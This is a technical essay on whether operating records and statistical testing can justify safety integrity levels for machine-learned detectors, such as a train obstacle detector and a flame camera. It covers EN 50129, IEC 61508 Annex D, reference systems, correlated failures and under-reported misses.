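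A network trained for the project on the railway's own pictures would not be pre-existing under EN 50129's definition, however long other developers had used the same network design. A network already sold for trams might qualify, but it would no longer do so once the supplier retrained it on main-line scenes. Even if a network did qualify, the developer would have to fit it into a software process built around requirements, design and testing, where trained networks have the gaps described earlier.

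EN 50716 recognises that developers often build general-purpose software and then configure it with application data. A maker could also argue that the program that runs a network is the general-purpose software and the trained parameters are only its data, but EN 50129 would then require evidence that the inputs behind that data are accurate in relation to the parts of the railway they describe. This would be hard to provide, because engineers can compare data about signals and points with a track plan, but a single network parameter describes nothing on the railway that they could compare it with. The maker could check the labels on the training pictures, but correct labels would not show that the network had learned the right distinctions.

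### Comparison with a reference system

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) adds a method for assessing technical, operational and organisational changes to a railway. The organisation making the change, called the proposer, first decides whether the change is significant for safety. The criteria include the worst credible result of a failure, novelty, complexity, and how easily the railway can monitor or reverse the change. An automatic obstacle detector would almost certainly count as significant, because a failure could kill people and the technology is new to most railways. The proposer would then have to carry out a full risk assessment and have an independent body examine it.

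The proposer can justify a risk by following a recognised code of practice, by comparison with a reference system, or by estimating the risk explicitly. The regulation defines a reference system as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level" and suitable for comparison. Notes - MCS's *Use of reference system*, a student's course notes, summarises the conditions in Annex I:

- the reference system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval in the country making the change;
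- its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system;
- its operating conditions are similar;
- its environment is similar.

If the new system is similar enough to the reference system to add no risk, the proposer can accept the risk. The reference system's safety measures then become requirements for the new one. The condition on current approval matters because railways keep equipment for decades, and an old system with an excellent history may still fall short of what an authority would accept today.

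The conditions set no minimum number of hours, and the history does not have to belong to the new component, so the route is attractive for a detector with no service record. A suitable comparison is hard to find, though, because the first learned detector to enter service has no learned predecessor. Suppose the railway already uses radar to check that level crossings are clear. The radar has a similar purpose, but it monitors one fixed area from the side, while the train detector views changing scenery from a moving train. The proposer might use the comparison for vehicles on crossings, but not for a person in a tunnel.

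### Can a human driver be the reference system?

On most trains the driver already watches the track, a practice more than a century old. The regulation's definitions do not make clear whether a proposer may use the driver as the reference system.

Several definitions support comparing the detector with a human driver. The European Commission's text defines a system as any part of the railway that undergoes a change, including an operational change. If a detector takes over the lookout, the part that changes includes the driver. EN 50129 also supports this reading, because it defines a function as something that equipment, people or both can perform. "Watch the track and brake for obstacles" is then one function that either the driver or the detector can carry out. The conditions on operation and environment are also easier to meet than with any other comparison, since the detector can run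 on the same trains, on the same line and in the same weather. Railways also still get approval for trains with drivers.

However, the regulation's definition of "technical system" explicitly excludes human operators and their actions. This shows that the drafters separated equipment from people where they wanted to, although the definition does not govern the term "reference system". The regulation also defines a "highly improbable" failure as one that occurs at most once in a billion operating hours. Engineers can set such a target for equipment, but nobody has measured how reliably drivers keep a lookout on that scale.

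The functions also differ, because a detector that recognises objects on the track does only part of what a driver does. A driver also notices children playing beside a fence, sounds the horn, hears unusual noises and calls the signaller. If the railway removes the driver, it has to find another way to do the rest of the driver's job.

What the driver's history proves is also unclear. The acceptable safety level is that of the whole railway, including its fences, signals and level-crossing barriers. At main-line speeds a train often needs more distance to stop than the driver can see, so safety may depend little on the driver watching the track. This could help the maker, because a small contribution is easier to match. But it also means a good accident record does not show how many obstacles drivers miss.

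Human and network failures also have different patterns. One driver may be tired on a particular morning while the others are alert, but every train in the fleet shares the network's faults. Drivers and the network could therefore miss the same share of obstacles on average and still pose different risks.

Finally, the driver's safety measures, which include medical checks, knowledge of the route and limits on working hours, do not transfer well. A set of test obstacles at measured distances is roughly equivalent to an eyesight test, but a limit on working hours has no equivalent.

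The driver is therefore a reasonable benchmark for a detector's performance, but a weak reference system for replacing the driver altogether. To use the benchmark, the proposer would have to measure how often drivers and the detector recognise the same obstacles, and most of that work is explicit risk estimation. The driver's long history can help set the required standard, but it is not evidence that the network meets it.

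The case is much stronger if the driver stays in the cab and the detector only gives warnings. The driver still watches the track, so the proposer mainly has to show that false warnings do not distract drivers and that trusting the detector does not make them watch less carefully.

### When one railway accepts another's approval

Cross-acceptance means that once one authority has accepted a product, others can accept it without further assessment. EN 50129 allows this for a generic product, which suits many kinds of application, and for a generic application, which suits one class of application. It rules out cross-acceptance for a specific application, which is a system as installed at a particular place.

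Electronic interlockings prevent signals and points from being set for conflicting train movements. A supplier can have its generic hardware, software and design process assessed once, then reuse that assessment at many stations. Each station still needs its own safety case, with evidence that the track data are correct and that the installation meets the application conditions, the limits within which the generic assessment is valid.

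The train detector is harder to divide this way. The assessment of a generic product has to be independent of the application, but the network's performance depends on the scenery, the light and the kinds of obstacles along the line. A supplier would have a better chance with a narrow generic application, such as low-speed trains on fenced urban lines. The application conditions could then set a maximum speed, a camera height and a minimum light level. But these conditions would cover only the differences the supplier had thought of, and a network may also react to differences that nobody considered important.

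Cross-acceptance transfers the independent assessment from one railway to another but creates no new operating evidence. If the original assessment relied on a short operating record, the second railway's safety case has the same weakness. *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022), from the EU's railway agency (ERA), explains that a railway must always assess the risks when it introduces a new element or modifies an existing one, however small the change. The aim is for other EU countries to recognise the results, but each railway still has to show that the detector works safely with its own brakes, trains and operating rules. It would have to repeat this work after an update to the detector's neural network.

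### Do SIL 4 systems achieve the failure rates their SIL implies?

Railway signalling has one of the longest records of software in safety functions, so it is a useful test of how much such records can prove. Short's paper at the ASPECT 2019 signalling conference, *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, estimated how often SIL 4 equipment had failed dangerously, counting both systematic and random failures. Short had to work out the operating time from public figures, mostly manufacturers' data sheets, and assumed that the number of units in service had grown steadily.

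| Equipment | Number in the source | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| On-board units of the European train control system (ERTMS) | 12,950 vehicles by 2018 | 300 million |
| SSI interlockings | About 750 by 2007 | 150 million |
| Westrace interlockings | More than 1,200 by 2014 | 150 million |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | About 400 by 2014, estimated from the number of signals | 60 million |
| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016 | 50 million |

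Short found no reports of accidents caused by unsafe failures of such systems in roughly 710 million hours. To avoid concluding that the accident rate was zero, he assumed one accident had happened, which gives 1.4 accidents per billion hours.

SILs refer to dangerous failures, however, and most of these cause no accident. Almost no figures on dangerous failures of electronic signalling are public, so Short estimated the ratio of dangerous failures to accidents from trains that passed signals at danger. In Britain between 1992 and 2001, potentially dangerous cases occurred about 200 times a year and led to four accidents in total, or one accident per 500 cases. He allowed a range of 100 to 1,000 dangerous failures per accident. This gives a rate between one dangerous failure per 10 million hours and one per million hours, which is the range for SIL 2.

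This calculation does not show that SIL 4 equipment performs at the level of SIL 2, because it starts from an accident that did not happen and leaves out a great deal of equipment. Short made a second estimate with twice the interlocking hours, plus 25 axle counters and 25 remote control units for every interlocking. The rate then fell to about one failure in 100 million hours, the edge of the SIL 4 range. He called this a conjecture that needed more data.

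The reporting of failures matters even more than the hours. Short knew first-hand of two or three unsafe failures, one of them during testing before the system entered service. If all three had occurred in the systems he counted, with no others, the rate would be about four per billion hours, well within SIL 4. The same operating time is therefore consistent with anything from SIL 4 to SIL 2, depending on how many failures went unrecorded. Short points out that if a signal wrongly showed "proceed" and nobody was there to see it, the railway would probably never find out. The train detector has an advantage if it stores its video, because engineers can later search the recordings for obstacles it missed.

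Short concluded that the published data were too limited for a definite answer, although he thought the industry might already have enough experience to provide one. Even a favourable answer would be of limited use in arguing for a learned component. His total combines several different products, all developed to the railway standards or the similar practice that preceded them, so it is evidence about that development process, which a trained network has not gone through. The detector would need its own operating hours, and a fleet of 1,000 trains running 16 hours a day would take about 120 years to match Short's total.

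## When does an operating record justify a failure rate?

Short divided an assumed number of accidents by operating hours to get a rate for SIL 4 equipment. The result predicts future failures only if they occur at random, at a steady average rate, and somebody notices them. A frozen network can come close to meeting these conditions when engineers count separate events, such as fires or encounters with obstacles. It is much further from meeting them when engineers count video frames, or when the same fog affects every train in a fleet.

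### How deterministic software can have a failure rate

A frozen network normally gives the same output each time it receives the same input, so chance enters through its surroundings, which determine what input comes next. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a deterministic program with a function that equals 1 for every input the program handles correctly and 0 for every input it gets wrong. The probability of failure on demand is the probability that this function equals 0 for an input drawn at random from the operational profile, which is the mix of conditions the component meets in service.

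A network's failure rate depends on its surroundings. Suppose the flame camera's network misses all hydrogen fires and recognises all others. If one fire in 200 is a hydrogen fire, the PFD is 0.005. In a plant where one fire in five is a hydrogen fire, the same network has a PFD of 0.2.

Schäbe and Braband extend the idea to software with memory, whose output can depend on every input since it started. They divide all possible combinations of input sequence and output into a large correct set and a small incorrect one. Each new input moves the software to another combination. Occasionally that combination is in the incorrect set, and an observer sees a failure.

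### From many rare faults to a Poisson process

Schäbe and Braband then count the failures from each fault separately. Fault *i* causes a failure every *a*ᵢ hours on average. The times between its failures can follow any distribution, as long as they are independent of each other. The total number of failures is the sum of these counts.

Grigelionis's 1963 theorem describes this sum when there are many faults and each one rarely causes a failure. Its two main conditions are that the individual rates 1/*a*ᵢ add up to a fixed total, λ, and that the chance of any single fault appearing in a given period approaches zero. The failures then approach a Poisson process with rate λ, whatever the distributions of the individual gaps. Schäbe and Braband compare this with the central limit theorem, in which the sum of many small, independent influences approaches a bell curve. Neither result holds if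 one influence dominates.

In a Poisson process, failures arrive at a constant average rate, and the time since the last one doesn't affect when the next will come. For example, 1,000 faults that each cause a failure once in a billion hours give a combined rate of one failure per million hours. After 900,000 hours without a failure, the expected wait is still a million hours.

The chance of seeing no failure in *T* hours is

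P(no failures) = exp(−λ*T*)

If a component fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in *T* hours falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. If a record of *T* hours contains no failures, engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*T*.

Schäbe and Braband list four assumptions behind the Poisson process:

- **Proportionality:** the chance of a failure in a short interval is roughly proportional to the interval's length.
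- **Singularity:** the chance of two failures in the same short interval is negligible.
- **Homogeneity:** the chance of a failure is the same in all intervals of equal length.
- **Independence:** a failure in one interval does not change the chance of a failure in another.

They require only that these conditions be plausible and hold approximately. The theorem lets them relax proportionality and homogeneity if failures are rare. They think singularity needs no discussion for a system with reasonable experience, and they regard independence and a stable environment as more restrictive.

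An operating record justifies a failure rate only if it covers similar components in typical surroundings that act on them at random, includes every failure, and logs all times of use. A frozen network can easily meet the last requirement because its computer can log when it is running, but the other two are much harder to meet.

Ladkin and Littlewood set a stricter condition on the operating environment, requiring past and future inputs to have an identical distribution, because a single difference can matter. For example, some software has a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The maker's service records don't include this combination because nobody uses the mode in normal operation. If a new user's equipment occasionally sends it, the software stops doing its job, even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones.

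They go further and conclude that, for an operating system with long service logs, the logged inputs would have to recur exactly. No camera could meet this condition, because two images of a pump hall never match pixel for pixel. The mathematics requires only that past and future images come from the same distribution. The images can differ, just as an opinion poll can predict an election without questioning every voter. The maintenance-mode example is still a useful warning for a network, since nobody has a list of the visual details that could have a similar effect.

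### Why video frames are not separate trials

For functions that act on demand, engineers can use the Bernoulli process, a series of trials, like coin tosses, in which each trial has the same probability of failure regardless of earlier results. Ladkin explains in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) that engineers first have to define a trial, with a known starting state, a trigger and an outcome. His example is a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor and clears all its memory after each use.

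A frozen network that judges each image separately keeps no memory from one image to the next, so in this respect it fits the statistical model better than most conventional software does. If the train detector follows objects across several images, engineers can reset it between encounters. Ladkin and Littlewood show that the whole sequence of inputs between two resets can count as one input.

A bigger problem is that successive images are not independent. A camera that takes 25 images a second produces 90,000 an hour, and each is nearly a copy of the one before. If the network misses a small flame in one image, it will probably miss it in the next. Counting each image as a separate test would therefore greatly exaggerate the evidence.

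In March 2018, an experimental Uber car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) reports that the car's sensors had detected her, but the system kept changing its classification during the five seconds before the collision. A camera running at 25 images a second would take 125 images in that time, perhaps some of them correctly labelled, but in a safety record the whole encounter is a single trial, with one demand and one failure.

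Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model that can measure the effect of such dependence. It has one probability for a failure in general and another, *q*, for a failure immediately after a failure. The trials are independent if the two are equal, and failures come in bursts if *q* is larger. For rare failures, their formula implies that *n* failure-free images limit the failure probability to about 3/((1 − *q*)*n*) instead of 3/*n*.

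If a typical miss lasts four seconds, or 100 images, then *q* = 0.99, and an hour of failure-free video provides as much evidence as 900 independent images, not 90,000. Even 900 is too high for the flame camera, because hardly any of those images contain a fire.

Analyses of conventional software can also confuse units of exposure. For the Therac-25, Schäbe and Braband assumed 20 patients a day and estimated about 50,000 treatments before the first overdose, but then called these 50,000 operating hours. With eight-hour days, the machines would have run for only about 20,000 hours. The difference does not affect their conclusion that the record was too short, but treatments were the better unit because one of the faults depended on how operators typed in each treatment.

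### When the whole fleet fails together

Choosing larger trials removes much of the dependence within one camera's record, but not the dependence between cameras. Suppose a certain kind of fog prevents the train detector from seeing the track, and 100 trains run on the same line for a year without such a failure. If the trains failed independently, this record would limit the failure rate to about 0.03 per train per year. But the fog would affect every train at once, so for this kind of failure the 100 trains provide no more evidence than one, and the limit rises to about three per train per year.

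Singularity becomes a problem for a learned component because identical networks processing similar scenes can fail within the same minute. Schäbe and Braband thought singularity needed no discussion. Fog can also become the dominant influence that the theorem rules out, if it causes a large share of all failures.

Salako and Zhao explain why failures tend to cluster. The inputs that make a program fail often lie close together, and changing conditions can move the system into such a region and keep it there for a while. Thickening fog in a valley would do this to a detector. Low sun would do it to flame cameras, since every west-facing camera in an area gets it in the same weeks. A hundred cameras that run from May to September accumulate over 40 years of combined service, but none of it includes the low sun of a November afternoon.

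Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that running a million copies for one hour each gives no confidence that a copy will keep working for two hours, let alone months. The total operating time is the same as for one copy running for a million hours, but more copies help only if they encounter different conditions.

Engineers can partly address the problem by counting episodes of fog and reporting results separately for each kind of weather. They can also spread the fleet over several regions, which is a statistical reason for the railway standard to require ten systems in different applications. The sample is then much smaller, since a railway with a million operating hours may have only a few dozen independent episodes of thick fog.

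### When failures are too frequent

The theorem also applies only if failures are rare, and a learned component may fail too often. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) tested a network that recognises railway signals, with 500 simulated runs for each combination of safeguards. The network reported many stop signals that were not there. One safeguard prevented most of the harm from these false reports by accepting signals only at known positions, but it could not help when the network missed a real signal, and the likelihood of a dangerous situation remained high.

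These were first experiments with a custom-built network, so they are weak evidence of what a finished product could achieve. Better evidence from railways may take time. In September 2026, Alstom staff wrote that the industry had so far applied AI only to functions that are not safety-critical (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*).

A failure rate can be measured even when failures are frequent. If a detector misses one person in 50, a thousand separate encounters will include about 20 misses, enough for a reasonable estimate. A Bernoulli process can model both common and rare failures, provided that the trials are independent and the failure probability stays the same. The problem is converting the result into an hourly rate, because misses per hour depend on how often the detector encounters people. A Poisson model with one constant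 rate would not distinguish a quiet line from a busy station.

### When nobody records the failure

All these calculations use actual failures, but a record contains only those that people or instruments noticed. Ladkin and Littlewood require a record with no missed failures and no false reports. They also warn that one failure can mask another. If a dirty lens blocks the flame camera's view during a fire, the investigators may blame the lens and never learn that the network would have missed the fire even with a clean lens.

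A missed flame or obstacle doesn't appear in the operating record unless something else reveals it. The plant will almost certainly learn that the camera missed a large fire, but a small fire that burns out overnight may leave no trace.

Suppose only a fraction *r* of failures reaches the record, and each failure has the same chance of doing so. Recorded failures then arrive at a rate of *r*λ, and the chance of an empty record is exp(−*r*λ*T*). With zero recorded failures, the 95% limit on the true rate becomes

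λ < 3/(*rT*), approximately

With a million operating hours and perfect recording, the limit is three failures per million hours. If only one failure in five is recorded (*r* = 0.2), the limit rises to 15 per million hours. At that recording rate, the railway would need five million operating hours to bring the limit back to three.

An empty record gives no information about *r*, so engineers have to estimate it another way. They could search a random sample of stored video for obstacles the detector missed, then check how many of those misses staff had reported. If staff had reported two out of ten, the best estimate would be 0.2, but such a small sample is also compatible with a value near 0.04. A cautious engineer would therefore ask for about 25 times the exposure instead of five times.

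A single value of *r* can also hide a gap in reporting. Staff might report most missed vehicles, because a collision with a car is hard to overlook, but never hear about people the detector missed at night. The formula would then give a reassuring overall limit even though the record contained no evidence about those people.

The count of demands can go wrong in the same way. If the railway counts obstacles from the detector's own log, every counted obstacle is one the detector found, so the detector's success rate is 100% by construction. The count has to come from another source, such as a second sensor, the driver's reports or a review of the video.

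Undetected failures also help to explain why, in Salako and Zhao's paper, a long run of successful tests can lower an assessor's confidence in a system. They calculate the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify from limited prior beliefs. In one example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that a system's PFD is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to show that it is below 10⁻⁴. If the assessor is sure the tests are independent, each success raises confidence in the 10⁻⁴ bound. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first but eventually falls, because a very long run of successes starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that somebody overlooked the failures.

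Confidence does not fall in this way if the system might have no faults, which is plausible for a simple reactor protection system. Salako and Zhao rule out that possibility for self-driving cars because the software relies on imperfect machine learning. In their driving example, confidence can keep growing if the record includes a few failures, but it eventually falls if the record has none. These are worst-case results, and an assessor with stronger evidence of independence could justify more confidence. The results still give the train detector's maker a good reason to publish the misses it finds, because these show that somebody is looking for them.

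### Can statistics treat a network as a black box?

Engineers disagree about whether statistics of this kind should count for any software, and trained networks have made the question more urgent. Much of the debate has taken place in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association. A black-box evaluation uses only the software's inputs and outputs.

Daniels and Tudor argue there that the Bernoulli model is "fundamentally flawed" for most software because the probability of success changes between runs. Their examples include a program that works 65,535 times before its counter overflows, and another that cannot handle 29 February. If started in March 2016, the second program would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and fail the next day. They accept the model for special cases, such as a simple interlock without memory. For other software, they prefer testing together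 with mathematical proof that the program meets its requirements. They point out that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B failed to implement its requirements correctly.

Ladkin replied that Daniels and Tudor had never defined a trial. A program that starts with its counter at 65,535 is in a different state from one that starts at zero, so these runs were not Bernoulli trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, called the leap-year case a textbook sampling mistake, since a proper sample would cover all the dates on which the program will run. They noted that the aviation argument is itself statistical, because it relies on decades of safe flights. Their best counterexample is the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which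 had to achieve a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³. Statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Demands on such a system may come a year apart, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent.

The replies are convincing on the mathematics, and the flame camera usefully resembles Sizewell B in that fires in different pump halls are rare and mostly unrelated. Daniels and Tudor's alternative is also largely unavailable for a network, because engineers cannot prove that the network meets its requirements if nobody can fully state what a flame looks like.

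But their warning about hidden dependence on the environment is more serious for a network than for ordinary software. Ladkin and Littlewood report a case in which developers assured assessors that their software did not use satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Those developers could read their code, but the maker of a flame camera has no comparable way to find out whether the network relies on the colour of a wall. This makes it hard to show that two pump halls are similar in the ways that matter.

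Ladkin's 2024 paper in the same journal discusses trained networks directly. He writes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle black-box software, whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse. Statistical methods could work in theory, but he notes that they remain controversial for safety software. He does not reject evidence from use, though, and says that experience and agreement with expert judgement and outcomes determine the accuracy of a network that looks for anomalies in medical scans.

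Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, want assessors to examine how the model works internally. They would still set the required SIL in the usual way, from the consequences of a failure. But they expect a trained model to keep making some errors, so they would treat these errors as random and set aside part of the random-failure allowance for them. At SIL 1, where the PFD may be at most 0.1, they suggest 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the model. The model's share has to cover both its calculated error probability and the uncertainty from learning on a limited sample.

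Some researchers consider a proven-in-use argument for AI impractical because developers would struggle to accumulate enough failure-free hours, and they conclude that assessors must analyse the model instead. Their worked example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement. They assume that the measurement follows a bell curve in each group, and admit that engineers would have to justify this in practice. Nobody knows the corresponding distributions for a network that reads millions of pixels, so its maker would still need observed failures to check any error probability from the analysis.

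## How much failure-free operation is needed?

At 95% confidence, a component needs 29 demands without a failure to support a SIL 1 claim and about 30,000 to support SIL 4. For functions rated by failures per hour, the range is 300,000 to 300 million failure-free hours. These numbers assume that the component does not change and that its failures meet the Poisson or Bernoulli conditions. A flame camera could reach the figure for SIL 2 if a large group of plants pooled their data on fires, or perhaps through a well-designed series of test fires. The hourly figures for SIL 3 and SIL 4 are so large that researchers have doubted since the early 1990s whether anyone can demonstrate them before a system enters service.

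### The two zero-failure formulas

The derivation starts with a component that only just misses its target. Suppose it fails λ times per hour, the highest rate the SIL allows. Its chance of getting through *T* hours without a failure is exp(−λ*T*). If that chance is only 5%, a clean record would be a lucky escape for this component and an even luckier one for a worse component. Engineers can then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. With *C* as the confidence level, they set the chance of a lucky escape to 1 − *C* and solve for *T*:

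exp(−λ*T*) = 1 − *C*, so *T* = −ln(1 − *C*) / λ

For separate demands, a component that fails with probability *p* gets through *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same step gives

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

The earlier limit of 3/*T* is for 95% confidence, and the 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded. The figures in the table come from applying both formulas to the weakest performance within each SIL, with demands rounded up to a whole number.

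| SIL | Hours, 70% | Hours, 95% | Hours, 99% | Demands, 70% | Demands, 95% | Demands, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 12 | 29 | 44 |
| 2 | 1.2 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 120 | 299 | 459 |
| 3 | 12 million | 30 million | 46 million | 1,204 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 4 | 120 million | 300 million | 460 million | 12,040 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more failure-free operation, while each step up in SIL requires ten times as much. Ladkin and Littlewood, who give rounded versions of the 95% and 99% figures, add that statistics alone are not enough when a component absolutely must meet its target, because some doubt always remains.

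### What one failure does to the record

If the record contains one failure, engineers have to calculate the probability that a component with a failure rate exactly at the limit would fail at most once. At 95% confidence, this probability is set to 0.05, which gives exp(−λ*T*) × (1 + λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* = 4.74/λ. A SIL 2 claim then needs 4.74 million hours instead of 3 million, or 473 demands instead of 299.

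The engineers have to choose between these plans in advance. Suppose they intend to stop at 299 demands but decide, after one failure, to continue to 473. A component with a PFD of exactly 0.01 can now pass at either point, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Daniels and Tudor take the stricter view that any failure restarts the count. The formula for one failure shows that this is unnecessary for a component that nobody changes, but they are right about a component that its developer repairs. They compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without a failure with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and gets ten fixes. Neither has a known fault at the end, but only the first gives good reason to expect another 10,000 hours without a failure.

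Good components can fail the test too. A camera with a PFD of 0.001, ten times better than SIL 2 requires, still has a 26% chance of missing at least one of 299 fires. At a PFD of 0.005, which also meets SIL 2, the chance is 78%. A maker that expects its camera to be only slightly better than the limit should therefore plan from the start for a test that includes more fires and allows some misses.

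### Annex D of IEC 61508-7

The requirements for proven-in-use software in IEC 61508 lead the reader to a similar table in Annex D of part 7, which is non-binding guidance. In the 2010 edition's table, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, SIL 2 needs 3,000 demands or 30 million hours at 95% confidence, ten times the figures above. The figures differ because the annex starts from the strictest performance in each SIL, while the table above starts from the weakest.

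The difference can cause confusion. Schäbe and Braband cite IEC 61508 for a minimum of 300,000 hours at SIL 1, but the annex gives 3 million. One cell in the reproduced table must also be a misprint, because it gives 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence, which is fewer than at 95%.

The larger figures are useful for a component that is only part of a safety function. If the controller and valves use nine-tenths of the permitted PFD at SIL 2, the flame camera must fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Showing this takes 2,995 fires detected without a failure, almost exactly Annex D's number.

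Critics object less to the arithmetic than to how people use it. Ladkin and Littlewood describe the annex as sparse and sometimes misleading, with much less information than a basic statistics course. Assessors have told them of developers who simply "put in the numbers" from past operation and expect a SIL in return. In *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list called the annex "awful" and reported that some developers do this even though the software has gone through many versions.

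The annex presents its approach as particularly suitable for operating systems, program libraries and compilers. Replying to an engineer who had quoted that passage, Ladkin (2015) said in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* that it clearly showed the annex needed revising. Ladkin and Littlewood illustrate the difficulty with a client who has logged about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants SIL 3. One run of an operating system lasts from start-up to shut-down, and runs may begin in different states. The Linux kernel, for example, leaves part of its memory uncleared as a source of random numbers. Even if the flame camera's network keeps no memory between images, it may run on an operating system that does.

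By the time the IEC circulated a draft of the third edition in 2022, nearly everyone agreed that the annex was insufficient, but there was much disagreement about what to add, according to a post quoted in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*. The 2010 figures remain in effect until that edition appears.

The annex also estimates whether past use has exercised everything a program can do. IEC (2000), the first edition of part 7, treats program properties as balls that a tester draws from an urn and puts back. Its example program has 7.5 million past runs, of which one in 100 meets the conditions for a valid test. If 4,000 different tests would cover the whole program, the 75,000 valid runs leave a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that some property was never tested.

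This calculation requires a list of properties that are all equally likely to appear. Nobody has such a list for a network that recognises flames, and some kinds of fire are more common than others. If one fire in 200 is a hydrogen fire, a record of 299 fires has a 22% chance of containing none. The 299 fires can support a claim about the average fire in that mix, but they may provide no evidence about a particular kind.

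### Why some standards accept 70% confidence

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires an upper confidence bound of at least 70% for the reliability data that plants use to calculate the PFD of a safety function. With no recorded failures, this reduces the required exposure to 1.2/λ, or 40% of the exposure needed at 95% confidence. A component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of recording no failures over that exposure. The rule applies to the data used in the calculation, so a plant with 120 detected fires would still have to meet the other requirements for prior use to qualify a flame camera for SIL 2.

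For road vehicles, Clause 14 of ISO 26262-8 covers proven-in-use arguments, and Morikawa and Matsubara list period of use, failure rate and number of operations among its quantitative criteria. In the 2018 edition, the strictest grade, ASIL D, requires 1.2 billion hours without an observable incident. That is how long a component must run without an incident to show, with 70% confidence, that its rate is at most one incident per billion hours.

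A carmaker with a million cars, each driven an hour a day, would reach that total in a little over three years. Few makers of process or railway equipment have that many units in service.

### Quiet hours and real fires

Ladkin and Littlewood use a household fuse to show how one device can have two functions. It carries current all the time and on rare occasions must break the circuit. Twenty years of working lights are good evidence that the fuse carries current, but they do not test whether it will melt when it should.

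Similarly, the flame camera's hours without a fire are evidence only about false alarms. Ten years without a false alarm show, at 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is at most about one in 29,000 hours. To support a SIL 2 claim about detecting flames, the camera must have detected 299 fires within its view, from independent incidents, without a miss.

A single pump hall with one fire every five years would take about 1,500 years to provide the roughly 300 fires needed. A company with 50 halls would take 30 years, and the maker would have replaced the network long before then. A scheme that pooled reports from 1,000 halls could reach that number in 18 months. If the camera may use only half of the permitted PFD, the number of fires needed rises to 598, and the pooled scheme would take three years.

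The table's hourly figures apply to functions that face frequent or continuous demands, and using them for the cameras would wrongly suggest SIL 3. Over five years, 1,000 cameras accumulate about 44 million hours, more than the 30 million listed for that level. The halls would have had about 1,000 fires in that time. If the cameras detected all of them, the PFD would be below 0.003, which supports SIL 2. If nobody checked how the cameras responded, the 44 million hours would support no claim about missed flames.

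The train detector faces frequent demands, so the hourly scale applies. Its dangerous failure rate is the number of obstacles it meets per hour multiplied by the probability of missing one. Suppose it meets one obstacle every 100 hours. The SIL 2 limit of one failure in a million hours then allows one miss in 10,000 obstacles, and the 3 million hours in the table must include about 30,000 encounters without a miss, as many as SIL 4 requires for a function with rare demands.

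The Therac-25 also shows that the wrong unit can reverse the conclusion. Schäbe and Braband counted its 50,000 treatments before the first overdose as operating hours and found them far short of the 300,000 hours needed for SIL 1. If the same treatments are counted as rare demands, the 95% limit is 6 failures in 100,000 treatments, which falls within the PFD range for SIL 4. At 20 treatments per eight-hour day, however, that limit equals 1.5 dangerous failures in 10,000 hours, which is 15 times the most that SIL 1 allows.

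On the same assumptions, the next 50,000 treatments included six overdoses, twice the rate that the clean record had seemed to rule out. Chance and the operators' faster typing may both have contributed to the excess.

### Can staged fires count?

A maker that cannot wait for 299 accidental fires could set test fires instead. If each test took 20 minutes, including putting the fire out and clearing the smoke, 299 tests would take about 100 hours. Even the 2,995 tests for SIL 3 would take roughly 25 working weeks.

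In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that nobody can test software to the reliability levels that aircraft controls require, but they made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. They calculated the average testing time before the first failure for a system whose probability of failing over ten hours is one in a billion. The average is 1.14 million years if the system receives ten inputs a second and tests run at the same speed, but 16 days if it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second.

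They thought such cases unusual, because a system with few inputs normally needs longer to process each one, and somebody has to check whether each answer is correct. Checking is hardly a problem with a staged fire, since the people who lit it know it is there. Fires are also rare enough in service that testing with staged fires is far faster than waiting for real ones.

It is harder to tell whether the fires are typical. Annex D requires the test inputs to have the same distribution as the demands in operation. Littlewood and Strigini set the same condition in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They report that engineers have met it in realistic industrial projects, where later operation confirmed predictions based on tests.

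Nobody knows the distribution of fires well. A tray of burning petrol on an open test ground lacks the pipes, steam and reflections of a pump hall, and no plant will let the maker set fire to a working pump. Repeating that test fire 299 times in one afternoon would provide evidence closer to that from one trial than from 299. The maker would need to vary the fuel, size, distance, lighting and background, preferably by drawing combinations at random from records of real fires. If the plant wanted the full SIL 2 evidence separately for petrol, hydrogen and three other fuels, the maker would need 299 fires for each, or 1,495.

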